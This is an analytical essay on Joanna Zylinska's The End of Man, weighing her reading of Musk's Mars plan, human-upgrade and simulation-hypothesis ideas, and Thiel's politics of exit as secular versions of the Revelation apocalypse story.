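# Joanna Zylinska on Silicon Valley's escape plans: Musk, Mars and salvation by technology

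## What is The End of Man, and why does it treat escape as a religious story?

Joanna Zylinska is a media philosopher and photographer who writes about how technology shapes the idea of the human. She is Professor of Media Philosophy and Critical Digital Practice at King's College London and interim director of its Centre for Attention Studies, according to the university's *Professor Joanna Zylinska* page. She was born in Poland and translated *Summa Technologiae*, a philosophical treatise by the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem, into English.

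In *The End of Man*, Zylinska (2018) objects to the belief that rescue will come from outside, either from another world or from a redesigned human being. She finds this belief throughout public discussion of the planet's future and reads it as a religious story with God taken out.

The book is number 24 in Forerunners, a University of Minnesota Press series that the publisher's *Forerunners* page describes as writing "between fresh ideas and finished books". The series editor, Danielle Kasprzak, promised peer-reviewed titles "in twelve weeks instead of twelve months", in a press release that the media theorist Parikka (2014) reposted in *Forerunners*. Zylinska's book is 69 pages long. In The Believer's interview *Eco-Thoughts*, she placed the series in "grey literature", somewhere between academic research and speculation. The book fits that description, as it covers whole positions in a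 paragraph and makes part of its argument through jokes.

Zylinska wrote *The End of Man* in response to the politics of 2016, above all the Brexit referendum and the rise of Donald Trump. She sees populist leaders as also offering rescue from outside, since they claim to come from beyond a failed system and put it right. In a post for the publisher's blog, *The End of Man, One More Time*, she describes a "procession of strongmen" who promise "earthly redemption and perpetual abundance". She paired the book with *Exit Man* (2017), a six-minute film of still photographs with a voiceover adapted from the book. Most of the photographs come from her own collection, which she calls a "local museum of the Anthropocene".

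### The Anthropocene told as an apocalypse

The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which humans have changed the Earth on a geological scale. Its proponents variously date its start to early farming, the Industrial Revolution, or the surge in population and energy use after 1945. When Zylinska wrote, geologists had not yet decided whether to recognise it as a formal epoch. The responsible subcommission has since voted against it by 12 to 4, with 2 abstentions (IBB-CSIC, 2024), and the International Union of Geological Sciences (2024) announced on 20 March 2024 that it had approved the result. In their *Joint statement by the IUGS and ICS on the vote*, the union and the International Commission on Stratigraphy still call the word an "invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system".

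The vote does little harm to Zylinska's argument, because she treats the Anthropocene as a story people tell about themselves and asks what kind of story it is. She was never defending it as a geological epoch.

Zylinska argues that people tell the story of the Anthropocene as an apocalypse. Seemingly endless growth uses up the planet, which leads to scarcity and finally extinction, so "peak oil" and "peak stuff" are followed by "peak man". She finds the same plot in texts far older than climate science, such as the *Epic of Gilgamesh* and the biblical books of Daniel and Revelation, and in television series such as *The Walking Dead*. Its politics vary. Some writers use the Anthropocene to indict capitalism, while others, such as the science writer Mark Lynas, use it to praise human ingenuity and recommend technical remedies.

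Zylinska dislikes the "finalism" in all of this, the habit of making sense of the present from an imagined end. Her objection is partly political, since a story that condemns humanity as a whole invites moralising, which leaves little room to ask who holds power over whom. Such a story also misdescribes the past by treating the end of the world as still to come. The apocalypse "is not distributed equally", she told The Believer, because many peoples have already gone through extinction, by environmental or political means.

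### The pattern from Revelation

The model for the escape story is the Book of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament. Zylinska begins with its sixth chapter, in which the sixth seal on a divine scroll breaks. An earthquake strikes, the sun turns black, the moon turns to blood and the stars fall. Kings, rich men, slaves and free men all hide in the same caves. She then moves to the last two chapters, in which a new heaven and a new earth replace the old ones. The saved live there in the New Jerusalem, a city of unlimited abundance with a river of life and a tree of life.

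Someone has to choose who will be saved from the ruin and reach the city. Revelation includes this choice in chapter 7, where an angel marks 144,000 servants of God before the destruction goes any further. Zylinska doesn't discuss the chapter or mention a chosen remnant, but the idea appears in her book in other words. She borrows the theologian Catherine Keller's remark that apocalypse is "absolutely optimistic for its own believers", even though it offers little hope for ordinary human history. Later she accuses Silicon Valley of leaving an "escape hatch" open for what she calls the "god class".

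Zylinska suggests that part of the grim appeal of the Anthropocene story is that extinction would treat rich and poor alike. The promise of escape removes that equality, because some people would get out of a shared crisis while it continued for everyone who stayed behind.

Zylinska understands why people already use the biblical images to describe environmental damage, since fossil fuels darken the sun, mines swallow the land, and rising seas move the Maldives "out of their places". She worries that the biblical ending comes with the images. In the author's manuscript, she writes that salvation is supposed to come from "a secularized yet godlike elsewhere". (The publisher's summary of *The End of Man* has "supernatural elsewhere", which leaves out the secular part, though the rockets and laboratories are meant to be real.) Nobody in the modern version mentions God, but help still comes down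 from outside and transforms the people it reaches.

One route to this elsewhere is to leave the planet, as in SpaceX founder Elon Musk's plan to settle Mars. The other is to upgrade the human being through biotechnology or artificial intelligence, until people become *Homo deus*, the god-human of Yuval Noah Harari's book title. In her blog post, Zylinska describes relocation as the fallback in case the upgrade fails or takes too long. She writes in the book that by either route, Man reaches the New Jerusalem "fully redeemed—and redesigned".

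Zylinska's claim is about the shape of a story, and her evidence for it is uneven. She says that many science papers on the Anthropocene contain a hope of rescue from elsewhere, but she cites none at that point. She then discusses a popular science book by Lynas, a bestseller by Harari, a newspaper article by the physicist Stephen Hawking and a conference talk by Musk. She does not show that any of these men took the plot from Revelation. Any plan for surviving a disaster, even a fire drill, moves from danger to safety, so that shape alone does not make a plan religious. Her comparison depends on the rest of the pattern, in which the survivors become something better than human and the old world, with its arguments about who owes what to whom, stops mattering. A Mars plan without those features would fit her reading much less well.

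### Who Man is

The hero of the story is Man, with a capital M. The term refers to the white, Christian, self-sufficient male figure whom Western thought has long treated as representing all humanity, not to individual men.

Zylinska turns to Wojciech Załuski, a Polish philosopher and conservative Catholic, to explain where Man comes from. In Załuski's account, early humans felt themselves to be part of nature, and death seemed a small disturbance in a life that went on. Over time, people came to see themselves as separate individuals, realized that they would die, and could not come to terms with it. Załuski calls this the tragic worldview, and he thinks Christianity answers it with the promise of eternal life. He sees the separation from nature as a sign of maturity.

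Zylinska accepts this history but draws the opposite conclusion from it. She argues that Man stands apart from nature only by disowning his kinship with women and non-binary people, and with animals, microbes and fungi. This lets him keep the dominion over "every creeping thing" that Genesis grants him. Escape comes naturally to such a figure because he already thinks of himself as separate from the Earth. Even the prophecy of his extinction flatters him, because it makes his fate the only one that matters. She describes him as wounded for a while but redeemed in the end, rising above "the geological mess he has created".

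Zylinska is troubled by "the gendered mode and tenor of this narrative". She says twice that the number of men is not her main concern, and remarks that she would much rather quote Barack Obama than Sarah Palin on healthcare. Parts of the book still sound like a complaint about men. She titles a chapter "Men Repair the World for Me", after Rebecca Solnit's essay "Men Explain Things to Me", and repeats a *Guardian* count that found one woman among the 29 scientists in the group that met in Berlin in 2014 to consider the new epoch.

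She calls that mode "masculinist", meaning that its stories are built on ideals of conquest, mastery and lone genius that a culture codes as male. The teller's gender doesn't determine whether a story is masculinist, so the headcount illustrates her point but doesn't support it. The support has to come from the language of the escape plans.

The "end of man" that Zylinska wants is the end of one figure's position as the main subject of history. She told The Believer that she was neither predicting nor desiring "the extinction of all white men". In the book, she shows concern for men whom the modern economy has discarded, and she concedes that rule by women would not guarantee anything better.

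### The feminist counterapocalypse

Zylinska judges every plan of escape against her own alternative, the feminist counterapocalypse. She takes its first part from Keller's *Apocalypse Now and Then* (1996). Keller describes an "apocalypse habit", a set of largely unconscious tendencies to keep thinking in terms of final endings. Denouncing the habit does not break it, because a promise to end apocalyptic thinking for good is itself a promise of a final ending. A counterapocalypse is therefore openly "a kind of apocalypticism", meant to interrupt the habit from inside by imitating its solemn tone with irony.

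That explains much of the book's style, starting with its title, a prophecy of doom about the end of Man's privilege. It also explains why Zylinska does not drop the apocalyptic vocabulary. She wants to keep the "drive for justice" that apocalyptic movements have often had. Keller still defends the word "apocalypse" for a related reason, writing in Canopy Forum's *Facing Apocalypse* (2022) that no other term quite conveys the "warning of imminent collective catastrophe".

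In her *Interview with Benedetta Milani* (2026), Zylinska says that talk of apocalypse has since given way to talk of collapse. Collapse sounds more sober and scientific, and it leaves people tired and resigned rather than afraid. Both ideas present the future as already settled. In her view, Silicon Valley has kept the apocalyptic story's promise of salvation.

The second part comes from *The Mushroom at the End of the World*, in which the anthropologist Anna Lowenhaupt Tsing (2015) follows the matsutake, an expensive delicacy in Japan, back to the people who gather it. In the forests of Oregon, these are immigrants from Southeast Asia and white Americans who have dropped out of regular employment, some by choice. They live with what Tsing calls precarity, "life without the promise of stability". She proposes treating precarity as the normal condition of the present, for forests as well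 as for workers, although people usually think of it as bad luck and an exception. She also uses the word to mean being vulnerable to others and changed by meeting them. She writes that people can't learn how to think about "collaborative survival" from tales of progress or tales of ruin.

Zylinska distinguishes accepting precarity from putting up with it. Drawing on the philosopher Judith Butler, she adds that everyone is exposed to harm, but political arrangements expose some people far more than others. Recognising that everyone is vulnerable creates a duty to address this inequality. Escape instead offers a few people a way to stop being vulnerable, without obliging them to help the rest.

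Both ideas rest on a view of the self. Following the feminist theorists Donna Haraway and Karen Barad, Zylinska starts with relations, rather than with the usual picture of a finished individual who then enters into relations with other people and the planet. Matter and energy interact, and temporarily form what humans call bodies and persons. The point is partly biological, since a human body is full of bacteria and depends on plants, fungi and other animals to stay alive. It is also ethical, because if others helped make me, I am responsible to them whether or not I consent.

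On this view the self is made of relations, so a traveller to Mars could not be the self-contained hero of the story. They would depend on other people and other organisms, such as their gut bacteria, at least as heavily as they did on Earth. Zylinska does not spell this step out, and it challenges only how the traveller is described, leaving open whether anyone should make the trip. She comes closer to the moral objection later, in the 2026 interview with Milani, where she says that the projects of immortality and escape amount to an attempt by their backers "to save themselves alone".

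Zylinska calls her proposal a "micro-vision". The book offers no "large-scale solutions to global ecological problems", and she chooses not to review the competing positions on the Anthropocene in detail. The most she hopes for, in a phrase she takes from Tsing, is "good-enough" worlds that always need revising.

Zylinska objects to the technofix, a technical remedy for a problem that is also political or economic, but she is not against technology. In the blog post, she says that a feminist counterapocalypse would contest many of the technical solutions on offer "while not being anti-technological itself". She told The Believer that any serious engagement with the planet has to come "from a position of technology", and that there is no pure nature to go back to. She objects to a rocket or a gene therapy only when someone presents it as salvation.

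## Why does she call Musk's Mars plan a masculine story?

Zylinska makes this criticism in "Exit Man", a chapter of about four manuscript pages that shares its title with her film. Musk appears only in the last two paragraphs. Before that, she uses Stephen Hawking as the model for the kind of hero she considers Musk to be, a genius who seems to need nobody.

### Hawking and the lone genius

The chapter starts with a passage from the physicist Hawking's article in the *Guardian* of 26 September 2016, published the day before Musk presented his Mars plan. Hawking hoped to be among the first private astronauts, whom he called "pioneers". He named nuclear war and an engineered virus as threats to life on Earth and concluded that humanity had no future unless it went to space. Zylinska sees this as a "familiar colonizing rhetoric" that carries gendered assumptions about dominion and conquest,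 and she sees behind it a fantasy of freeing the mind from the body.

The explorers and pioneers come from Hawking's own words, but Zylinska takes the bodiless mind from his public image, drawing on Hélène Mialet's study *Hawking Incorporated* (2012). Mialet examined how a man who had lost speech and movement could work as a famous scientist. She found that he relied on a network that included a computer, a speech synthesizer, a personal assistant, a graduate assistant and nurses. This network made possible "the genius we all know", and the public then took that genius as a sign that science is the work of pure minds.

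In Zylinska's summary, Mialet treats Hawking as an extreme example of the many great men who have relied on wives, secretaries, cleaners and research assistants, as well as on instruments and buildings. The myth of the lone genius depends on these helpers staying out of sight.

This is the strongest step in the chapter's argument, because "masculine" here refers to hiding one's dependence on others more than to swagger. Everyone depends on others, but in the myth one man appears not to, and much of the work left out is work that people have expected women to do. Hawking is an awkward example, though. A severely disabled man who asks to fly into space isn't really pretending to have no body, and he would have needed much of his network to come with him.

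Zylinska then turns from the genius to the astronaut. She says that promoters of planetary travel present it as an adventure led by a few bold men, and she calls the gendered connotations "quite explicit". Her evidence here is a line from the Book of Revelation, where the New Jerusalem comes down from heaven "prepared as a bride adorned for her husband". She jokes that many would-be colonisers can't wait to meet this bride, but no coloniser in the chapter talks about one. The verse fits the religious pattern she has already described, but it isn't evidence that anyone planning a trip to Mars thinks of the planet as a wife.

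### What Musk said in Guadalajara

Zylinska's "case in point" is Musk's keynote at the International Astronautical Congress in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 27 September 2016. He proposed a fleet of reusable ships that would each carry about 100 people to Mars. She contrasts him with earlier dreamers who had hoped to find life there, such as the astronomer Percival Lowell, who mistakenly believed that the planet had canals. Musk wanted to take life to Mars "in the form of human cargo". The phrase suits the talk, since Musk worked out the ticket price from an estimated $140,000 for each ton delivered.

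She worked from press reports, citing two *Guardian* articles and one from Business Insider in her notes for these paragraphs, but not the talk or the version Musk published in 2017. The reports gave the main facts correctly but made the plan sound more urgent and more definite than Musk did.

In *Making humans a multiplanetary species*, an informal transcript of his keynote and the questions after it, Musk does say that humanity has "two fundamental paths", either to stay on Earth until some extinction event or to become a spacefaring civilisation. He immediately adds that he has no "immediate doomsday prophecy", a disclaimer that also appears in *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, the text he published in the journal *New Space*. Zylinska leaves it out and introduces the space plans as a response to "an impending apocalypse on Earth". That is close to Hawking's article, but Musk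 gave no date for the danger. He told a questioner that Earth would be a good place for a long time and that the plan was "not about everyone moving to Mars", a remark Drake (2016) reported in *Elon Musk* for *National Geographic*.

Zylinska also writes that Musk aimed to have a million people on Mars within the next 40 to 100 years, but Musk counted those years from the first ship's departure. He thought a city would need at least a million people to survive without Earth. At 100 passengers a ship, that meant 10,000 trips and eventually a fleet of about 1,000 ships. Earth and Mars are well placed for the journey only once every 26 months, and he guessed that the city would need 20 to 50 of these opportunities.

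The 2022 start date is the least reliable of her details. The *Guardian* reported that crewed missions "could begin as soon as 2022", according to a copy of the article saved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories. Zylinska turned this possibility into a plan to start colonising Mars that year. In the keynote, Musk called his timeline "intentionally fuzzy". He said Mars flights might be possible in about ten years if things went "super well", and that there was a good chance SpaceX would fail.

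Finally, Zylinska reports that Musk stressed that the first travellers must be "prepared to die". He said this when asked who the first "men and women, and maybe children" on Mars should be. He advised against sending children and warned that the risk of death would be high. The "prepared to die" remark is the most heroic thing he said that day, but he then added that it mattered less who went first than how soon a self-sustaining civilisation existed. The 2017 article omits the questions and the "prepared to die" remark.

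### Rockets, frontiers and the first man on Mars

In the keynote video, Zylinska sees "pointy and hard bullet-like rockets with rounded heads", which steam and throb before they pierce the Earth's "pink and soft atmosphere". She calls the video "CGI space porn of the highest caliber", a pun on "space porn", which was already common slang for gorgeous pictures of space.

The joke is deliberate mockery. In their 2026 interview, Zylinska and Milani discuss what feminism can do about the "performative masculinity" of technology's leaders, and Zylinska recommends irony, pastiche and "taking the piss". She thinks these men are afraid of being laughed at. Mockery may well weaken a man's self-importance, but it can't establish that his plan is masculine. Rockets are long and pointed because they have to get through the air. Readers gave the obvious reply in the comments on a Why Evolution Is True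 blog post, *The patriarchy of space exploration* (2018), where one wrote, "Sometimes a starship is just a starship". Musk told the audience that SpaceX had made the video from its own engineering models, not artist's impressions, and the throbbing and the softness come from Zylinska's description of it.

She would have found better evidence in the talk. Musk spoke of a "Mars colonial fleet" and compared the settlers with the people who went to the English colonies in North America. He likened his transport system to the Union Pacific railroad, which sceptics had called a dumb idea because hardly anybody lived in California. The comparison leaves out the large Native population that lived there before American settlers arrived. He said that Earth no longer had a physical frontier and that space was the new one. He invited his listeners to be "among the founding members of a new planet".

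This is the colonising language that Zylinska attributes to space advocates in general, and it is masculinist in her sense of the word. An essay published by the Society for Cultural Anthropology finds the same imagery in the film *The Martian*, describing its stranded astronaut as a "heroic white proto-capitalist settler on a red frontier", and later names Musk as its author's favourite Martian. One difference in Musk's favour is that Mars, as far as anyone knows, has no inhabitants to dispossess.

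Much of the keynote makes the trip sound more like a cruise than Zylinska's story of bold men going where few would dare. Musk wanted a ticket to cost about as much as a median American house, around $200,000, and later perhaps half that. He said that almost anyone could save up for one and that a few days of training would be enough. The ship would have a restaurant and zero-gravity games, and Mars would have pizza joints. He also made fun of himself, recalling that SpaceX in 2002 had consisted of "carpet and a mariachi band" and that its first three rockets failed.

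Musk was also fairly open about the help he had received. He thanked NASA for backing SpaceX after a crash, praised the engineers who had worked seven days a week before the talk, and encouraged other companies to compete. But the people he thanked were funders and engineers, and he did not mention anyone like the nurses, wives and cleaners in Mialet's account.

Much of the portrayal of Musk as a hero came from his audience. One questioner offered him a comic book about the first man on Mars and said that the hero looked like him. Another asked, "on behalf of all the ladies", to come up and give him a kiss. Asked whether he meant to be the first man on Mars himself, Musk said he probably wouldn't be, because the risk of death was high and he wanted to see his children grow up. Fortune (2016) ran a separate story on that answer. Commentators quoted in the *Guardian* also compared Musk with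 Iron Man's Tony Stark, a comparison Zylinska repeats.

Musk did claim another kind of heroic role, as the man who makes the pioneers' journey possible. He told the audience that his main reason for accumulating wealth was to make life multiplanetary. His biggest fear about dying in space was that investors would take over SpaceX and abandon Mars for profit. Robert Zubrin, founder of the Mars Society and a leading advocate of settlement, told Bloomberg (2016) that Musk wanted "eternal glory for doing great deeds". Young (2024) saw a similar ambition in the rivalry between Musk, Jeff Bezos and Richard Branson, and called it "macho-individualism". Zubrin's remark is more useful because he shared Musk's goal and had no feminist case to make.

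### Does it matter that women support the plan?

Women have helped to run SpaceX and to promote life in space, so it is reasonable to ask how Musk's Mars plan can be a masculine story. Gwynne Shotwell was the company's president when Musk gave his talk. Bloomberg reported that she had said in 2014 that she would gladly go to Mars, but not among the first, because it would be like "extreme camping". In 2018 she called Mars a "fixer-upper planet". Carolyn Henson co-founded the L5 Society, which campaigned for space colonies from 1975.

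Zylinska has already said that the number of men is not her main concern. Her fuller answer would probably follow her criticism of *The End of Men*, in which the journalist Hanna Rosin argues that the modern economy suits women better than men. Zylinska objects that Rosin treats feminism as catching up while the system's inequalities stay in place. She says much the same about *Lean In*, Sheryl Sandberg's advice to ambitious women. By her reasoning, a woman who runs a rocket company has gained an important role in the same story.

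The reply works, but if Shotwell's position can't count against the claim, Zylinska can't use the shortage of women in space to support it. Dovey (2018), in *Elon Musk and the Failure of Our Imagination in Space*, reports 61 women among more than 500 space travellers. These figures are good evidence of unequal access to spaceflight, but they reveal little about the story Musk was telling.

Zylinska's sources also suggest that women might change the story by joining it. She quotes Tsing, who observes that people of both sexes, in many countries, have demanded the standing that only Man used to enjoy, and that their presence undermines the old figure. Shotwell's metaphors may be a small example. She describes the same destination as Musk, but in terms of camping and home repair rather than conquest, and the heroic tone is mostly gone. A fixer-upper is still a property for someone to own and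 improve, however.

So the gender claim holds for some of the ways Musk and his admirers present the plan, but it doesn't show that settling Mars is masculine in itself. Some objections to settlement don't depend on gender. Shaw argues in *The Way Home* that the politics of space migration perpetuates myths of human exceptionalism. That criticism would apply equally to a mission designed and flown by women.

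### Sarah Sharma on exit and care

The media theorist Sarah Sharma offers a firmer basis for the claim in her essay "Exit and the Extensions of Man". She treats exit as the opposite of care. A person can walk away from a shared situation because others stay and look after that person's dependants, and women have rarely been as free as men to leave. On this argument, exit is masculine because of who gets to go and who is left with the work, not because of the rocket's shape. Mialet's nurses and cleaners gave Zylinska most of what she needed for this argument, but she used them to explain the myth of genius and did not ask who would do their work on Mars or carry on doing it on Earth.

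Musk's arithmetic looks odd in light of Sharma's question. He gets to a million people by multiplying 100 passengers by 10,000 flights. The calculation leaves out births, raising children and nursing the sick, although he mentions iron foundries and expects a long labour shortage. This is partly because he was giving a talk about transport, and he said that SpaceX's goal was to build the means of getting to Mars. But he also promised a self-sustaining city, which would need people to have children and care for each other.

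Musk gave his wish to see his children grow up as his reason for not going first, and this was the clearest reference to care in the session. It supports Sharma's view that care keeps people where they are. Because it came from a father, it also complicates a simple division between men who leave and women who stay.

### The plan from 2016 to December 2026

No settlers had left for Mars by the end of 2022, and SpaceX never sent the uncrewed Dragon capsules that Musk had hoped to land there from about 2018. The delay is little evidence for or against Zylinska's reading, because prophets of the end times and rocket engineers are both known for postponing their dates, and Musk had warned that he might fail. But it does make her picture of billionaires about to leave look premature.

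In February 2026, Musk turned to building a city on the Moon first. Ten years earlier, he had argued against the Moon because it is small, has no atmosphere, has fewer resources than Mars, and has a day that lasts 28 Earth days. Zylinska could fairly say that the change supports her, since Musk still promises a new home beyond Earth after setting aside his reasons for choosing Mars. But the Moon is only a few days away, so its residents could get supplies or come home without waiting 26 months for the planets to line up. That makes a lunar city a much less convincing escape and its founders less like lone pioneers.

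SpaceX's 2026 share prospectus supports Zylinska's argument better than anything she cites in "Exit Man". In 2016, Musk presented an excited crowd with a choice between extinction and space. The company now presents investors with the same choice, invoking the fate of the dinosaurs. The prospectus also describes an award to Musk of a billion shares, tied to a Mars colony of a million people and a company valuation of $7.5 trillion.

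The colony in that condition is the same size as the city he described in Guadalajara. A million people would have to build it and keep one another alive there, and one man would collect the reward. This closely matches Mialet's account of how a network's work becomes one person's achievement. The arrangement is weaker evidence about gender, because companies routinely reward chief executives for the work of thousands of employees, and a woman in Musk's position might have negotiated similar terms. The Mars condition is also relevant to his old fear about investors, because it gives the man in charge a very large financial reason not to drop the goal.

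In December 2026, Musk said he hoped to land an uncrewed ship on Mars in five or six years, around 2031 or 2032. That is roughly a decade after the date in Zylinska's chapter, and the ship would carry no crew who had to be "prepared to die". Until a crew follows, the only heroic role is the one Musk gave himself in 2016, as the founder who stays on Earth and makes the journey possible.

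## How do AI, human upgrades and the simulation hypothesis fit the same pattern?

In Zylinska's account, people who expect the Earth to become harder to live on first seek to make humans tougher, with Mars as the fallback. The present body then seems obsolete, and she calls its upgraded replacement Man 2.0. Ranking upgrades ahead of Mars is her own idea, since she cites nobody who wants to go to Mars only if immortality doesn't arrive in time.

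Zylinska sees Man 2.0 as a comeback. Writers such as Haraway and Tsing had challenged Man's special status by describing humans as one species entangled with many others, but in her view the idea of the Anthropocene restored it. She follows the theorists Tom Cohen and Claire Colebrook, who argue that when "we" discover that we are a destructive species, "we" treat the discovery as a reason to regroup and live on.

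### Lynas and Harari on becoming gods

Mark Lynas used to destroy genetically modified crops as an environmental activist. In *The God Species* he explains why he changed his mind. He came to think that the green movement often made things worse, for instance when coal plants were built in place of cancelled nuclear ones, and that people should use science to manage the planet deliberately. Zylinska finds these views "blandly unproblematic", but she objects that he refuses to consider limits on growth or any challenge to capitalism, and that his religious metaphors hide how unequally managing the planet would affect people.

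Lynas opens with a retelling of Genesis in which Man says "Let there be life". This refers to a 2010 experiment in which the entrepreneur Craig Venter's laboratory made a synthetic genome that began to reproduce. Zylinska points out that Venter's team put the genome into an existing bacterial cell after removing the cell's own DNA, so they had borrowed nearly everything that made the resulting cell alive. She makes the same complaint about the lone genius, whose helpers stay out of sight.

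Lynas uses religious language himself, which makes him better evidence than Musk for a secular story with a biblical plot. But he is a poor example of Man 2.0, because the humans he calls gods have ordinary bodies, use nuclear power and stay on Earth to look after it. Zylinska can fairly call his programme a technofix, but it doesn't offer people an escape, except from an argument about economic growth.

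Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* fits the pattern much better. Harari argues that the richer parts of the world have largely brought famine, plague and war under control, which leaves the body as the remaining barrier. Death becomes a "technical glitch" to repair. He cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil and two investors, Bill Maris of Google Ventures and the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, and concludes that "equality is out—immortality is in". Thiel had already rejected "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual", along with heavy taxation and totalitarian rule, in his 2009 Cato Unbound essay *The Education of a Libertarian*.

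Zylinska accepts that Harari mostly describes these ambitions without endorsing them, and his line about equality can be read at least as easily as a warning. But she objects that he still imagines the human as a separate unit with replaceable parts. She calls this figure a "solipsistic Robocop" who may survive because he is better than other species at teaming up with other Robocops. The joke contradicts itself, because a creature that survives by cooperating is hardly solipsistic. She can still say that the cooperation Harari describes is among humans and leaves out the microbes and other species they depend on.

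In the interview with Milani, Zylinska says that technology's leaders treat death as a problem they can solve with "more data, more compute, more capital". She sees ageing as a part of life that brings loss and sometimes wisdom, and she warns feminists against romanticising it. But doctors also treat causes of death as technical problems, one at a time, and few people would call a heart operation an attempt to escape finitude. She doesn't say how to distinguish medicine from the pursuit of salvation. Thiel's sentence clearly belongs to the second, since it rejects death as such, but a drug that gave people ten more healthy years would be much harder to classify.

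### AI builders as "creators and saviors"

AI has only a small role in *The End of Man*, mostly as one way to upgrade people. It has a larger role in Zylinska's blog post, where she suggests that prophecies about AI replacing humanity are a response to the environmental crisis, though perhaps not a direct or acknowledged one. In both cases, an "eternal man" causes the disaster and then turns out to have the means to repair it.

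She put this most clearly in 2019, when she told The Believer that people working on AI present it as a future superintelligence that will transcend the human. Their task is then to make sure it is benevolent and doesn't wipe "us" out, which makes them "both creators and saviors". Meanwhile, she said, companies were introducing "far less godlike" systems that deskilled workers and spread surveillance.

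This describes well the awkward position of people who warn of a danger while building it and offering protection from it. It doesn't show that the warning is false or the protection worthless. A company that makes dangerous chemicals ought to work on containing them, and nobody regards its safety engineers as saviours for doing so. The religious reading also requires the promise of a changed humanity, which only some AI builders make.

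### What the simulation argument says

Zylinska's strangest example is the idea that people already live inside a computer. She names Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who embrace it, and calls it "time travel without relocation or expense". It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

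1. Humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of civilisations like ours reach the posthuman stage, that a fraction *q* of those want to simulate their ancestors, and that each of these runs *N* simulations on average. The share of all people with human experiences who live in simulations is then *pqN* / (*pqN* + 1). If only one civilisation in a hundred gets that far, and only one in a hundred of those is interested, but each runs a million simulations, then *pqN* is 100 and about 99 per cent of such people are simulated. Bostrom thinks *N* would be enormous. By his estimate, a computer the size of a planet could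 run the whole mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. So at least one of his three propositions must hold: *p* is close to zero, *q* is close to zero, or the share is close to one. The last step is that if nearly everyone with experiences like yours is simulated, and you have no evidence about which group you are in, you should think that you probably are too.

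Someone can accept the argument without accepting the third proposition. In 2003, Bostrom recommended dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure.

Zylinska quotes Bostrom's three propositions correctly and notes that he doesn't choose the third. She then discusses a "simulation theory" whose supposed evidence is that the universe is mathematical and made of small pieces, like the pixels of a video game. Bostrom's argument doesn't use this evidence. He thinks simulators would fill in microscopic detail only where somebody was looking, so the small-scale structure of physics would reveal little about whether we live in a simulation.

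### Does it comfort the powerful?

Zylinska thinks the simulation hypothesis reassures people with money and power that "things will change while also staying the same". To her, the gods who run the simulation seem to be a copy of the present economic order, presented as a law of nature.

The simulation hypothesis is useless as an escape plan, because knowing about a simulation doesn't let anyone leave it. A billionaire inside one would be at the mercy of whoever owned the computer. Bostrom adds that even the simulators might be simulated, and that their own simulators could punish them. He does offer two consolations, which apply to the poor as well as the rich. We may hope that we live in a simulation because that would make early extinction less likely, and an afterlife "would be a real possibility".

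The best support for Zylinska's claim appeared seven years after her book, in a section by Bostrom headed "What if one is Elon Musk?" Bostrom imagines a very famous person who finds their own importance too unlikely to be luck. Simulators might take a special interest in such people, and might run simulations that need less computing power because only a few key figures are conscious. The famous would then have an additional reason to think themselves simulated. Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning "murky". In 2003 he had written that simulations of a single mind, the extreme case, would have to outnumber complete ones by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people lived in them.

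A person who believed that other people were only extras in a simulation could escape those people's claims on them, since extras don't suffer. A rich person in a simulation could be better off than their neighbours only in this sense.

Zylinska suggests that the simulation hypothesis comforts people by giving them an excuse, but she cites nobody who has used it that way, so her claim remains a guess about its appeal. Bostrom, by contrast, says that people in a simulation should do much what they would do anyway, including brushing their teeth and being kind to other people and animals.

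### Can a mind run on any material?

Bostrom's argument depends on substrate-independence, the idea that a mind can run on more than one kind of physical material. He assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. Zylinska describes this assumption as the much broader belief that *life* is a set of computations that can run in any medium.

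Zylinska objects that nobody can separate life cleanly from the body that lives it. She sees life as a process across a whole organism, or even a cluster of organisms, and thinks people who imagine transferring it to a machine have brought back the Christian soul under another name. She allows that life might one day exist in something other than carbon, but she rejects the sharp division between a material and a content that stays the same when it moves to another material.

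This works well against the hope of living forever by uploading oneself, where it matters a great deal whether the mind in the computer is still the same person. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument, which needs only new minds that start out in a computer. He can also accept that hormones and other chemicals shape thought, provided they do so by affecting the brain's computations. If gut bacteria matter too, the simulators can include them by using more computing power. To block the argument, Zylinska would have to show that no computation could be conscious, which she doesn't try to do.

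### Encystment, from Lem to Brexit

Zylinska's third kind of escape is into an artificial reality, which requires no journey or new body. Stanisław Lem used the word "encystment" for how a civilisation might seal itself inside such a reality, "a world within a world". It could do this to delay its collapse when it received more information from nature than it could handle and began to lose control of its own stability.

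Zylinska applies the word "encystment" to "walls, barriers, bans, and exits". Here the excess is human bodies, which politicians describe as floods of immigrants and a refugee crisis, and the shell is a closed border. She counts Brexit, Trump's rise and the American far right's wish for "separate territories for separate tribes" among the results. In 2026 she said that encystment had intensified, pointing to British rhetoric against migrants in small boats and to the militarised American border.

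The comparison partly fits the Brexit campaign, which promised voters that they would take back control. But Lem was writing about a whole civilisation that withdraws from nature. A border separates people from one another and leaves both sides in the same climate. A simulated world is much closer to what he had in mind. Brexit also had causes that have little to do with the end of the world, and Zylinska admits that she is painting "in rather thick brushstrokes".

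### Entrepreneurs who call it exit

Some technology investors openly use the language of escape. Zylinska mentions Thiel only as a funder of research on death, and the comparison that follows is not hers.

In his Cato Unbound essay, Thiel wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible" and that libertarians should look for "an escape from politics in all its forms". He considered cyberspace, outer space and settlements on the ocean as possible escapes. He thought outer space offered the most room, but he did not expect a libertarian future there before the second half of this century. He also complained that welfare recipients and women voters had made capitalist democracy a contradiction in terms, but later added that he didn't want to take anyone's vote away.

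Thiel is the clearest case of exit in this discussion, because he wants to get away from other people's votes. He thinks the fate of the world may depend on "a single person" who builds the right machinery, which is the lone hero Zylinska describes. Yet he also warns against "technological utopianism", the belief that technology will bring freedom by itself. He calls the future a close race that his side could lose, while in Revelation the outcome is certain.

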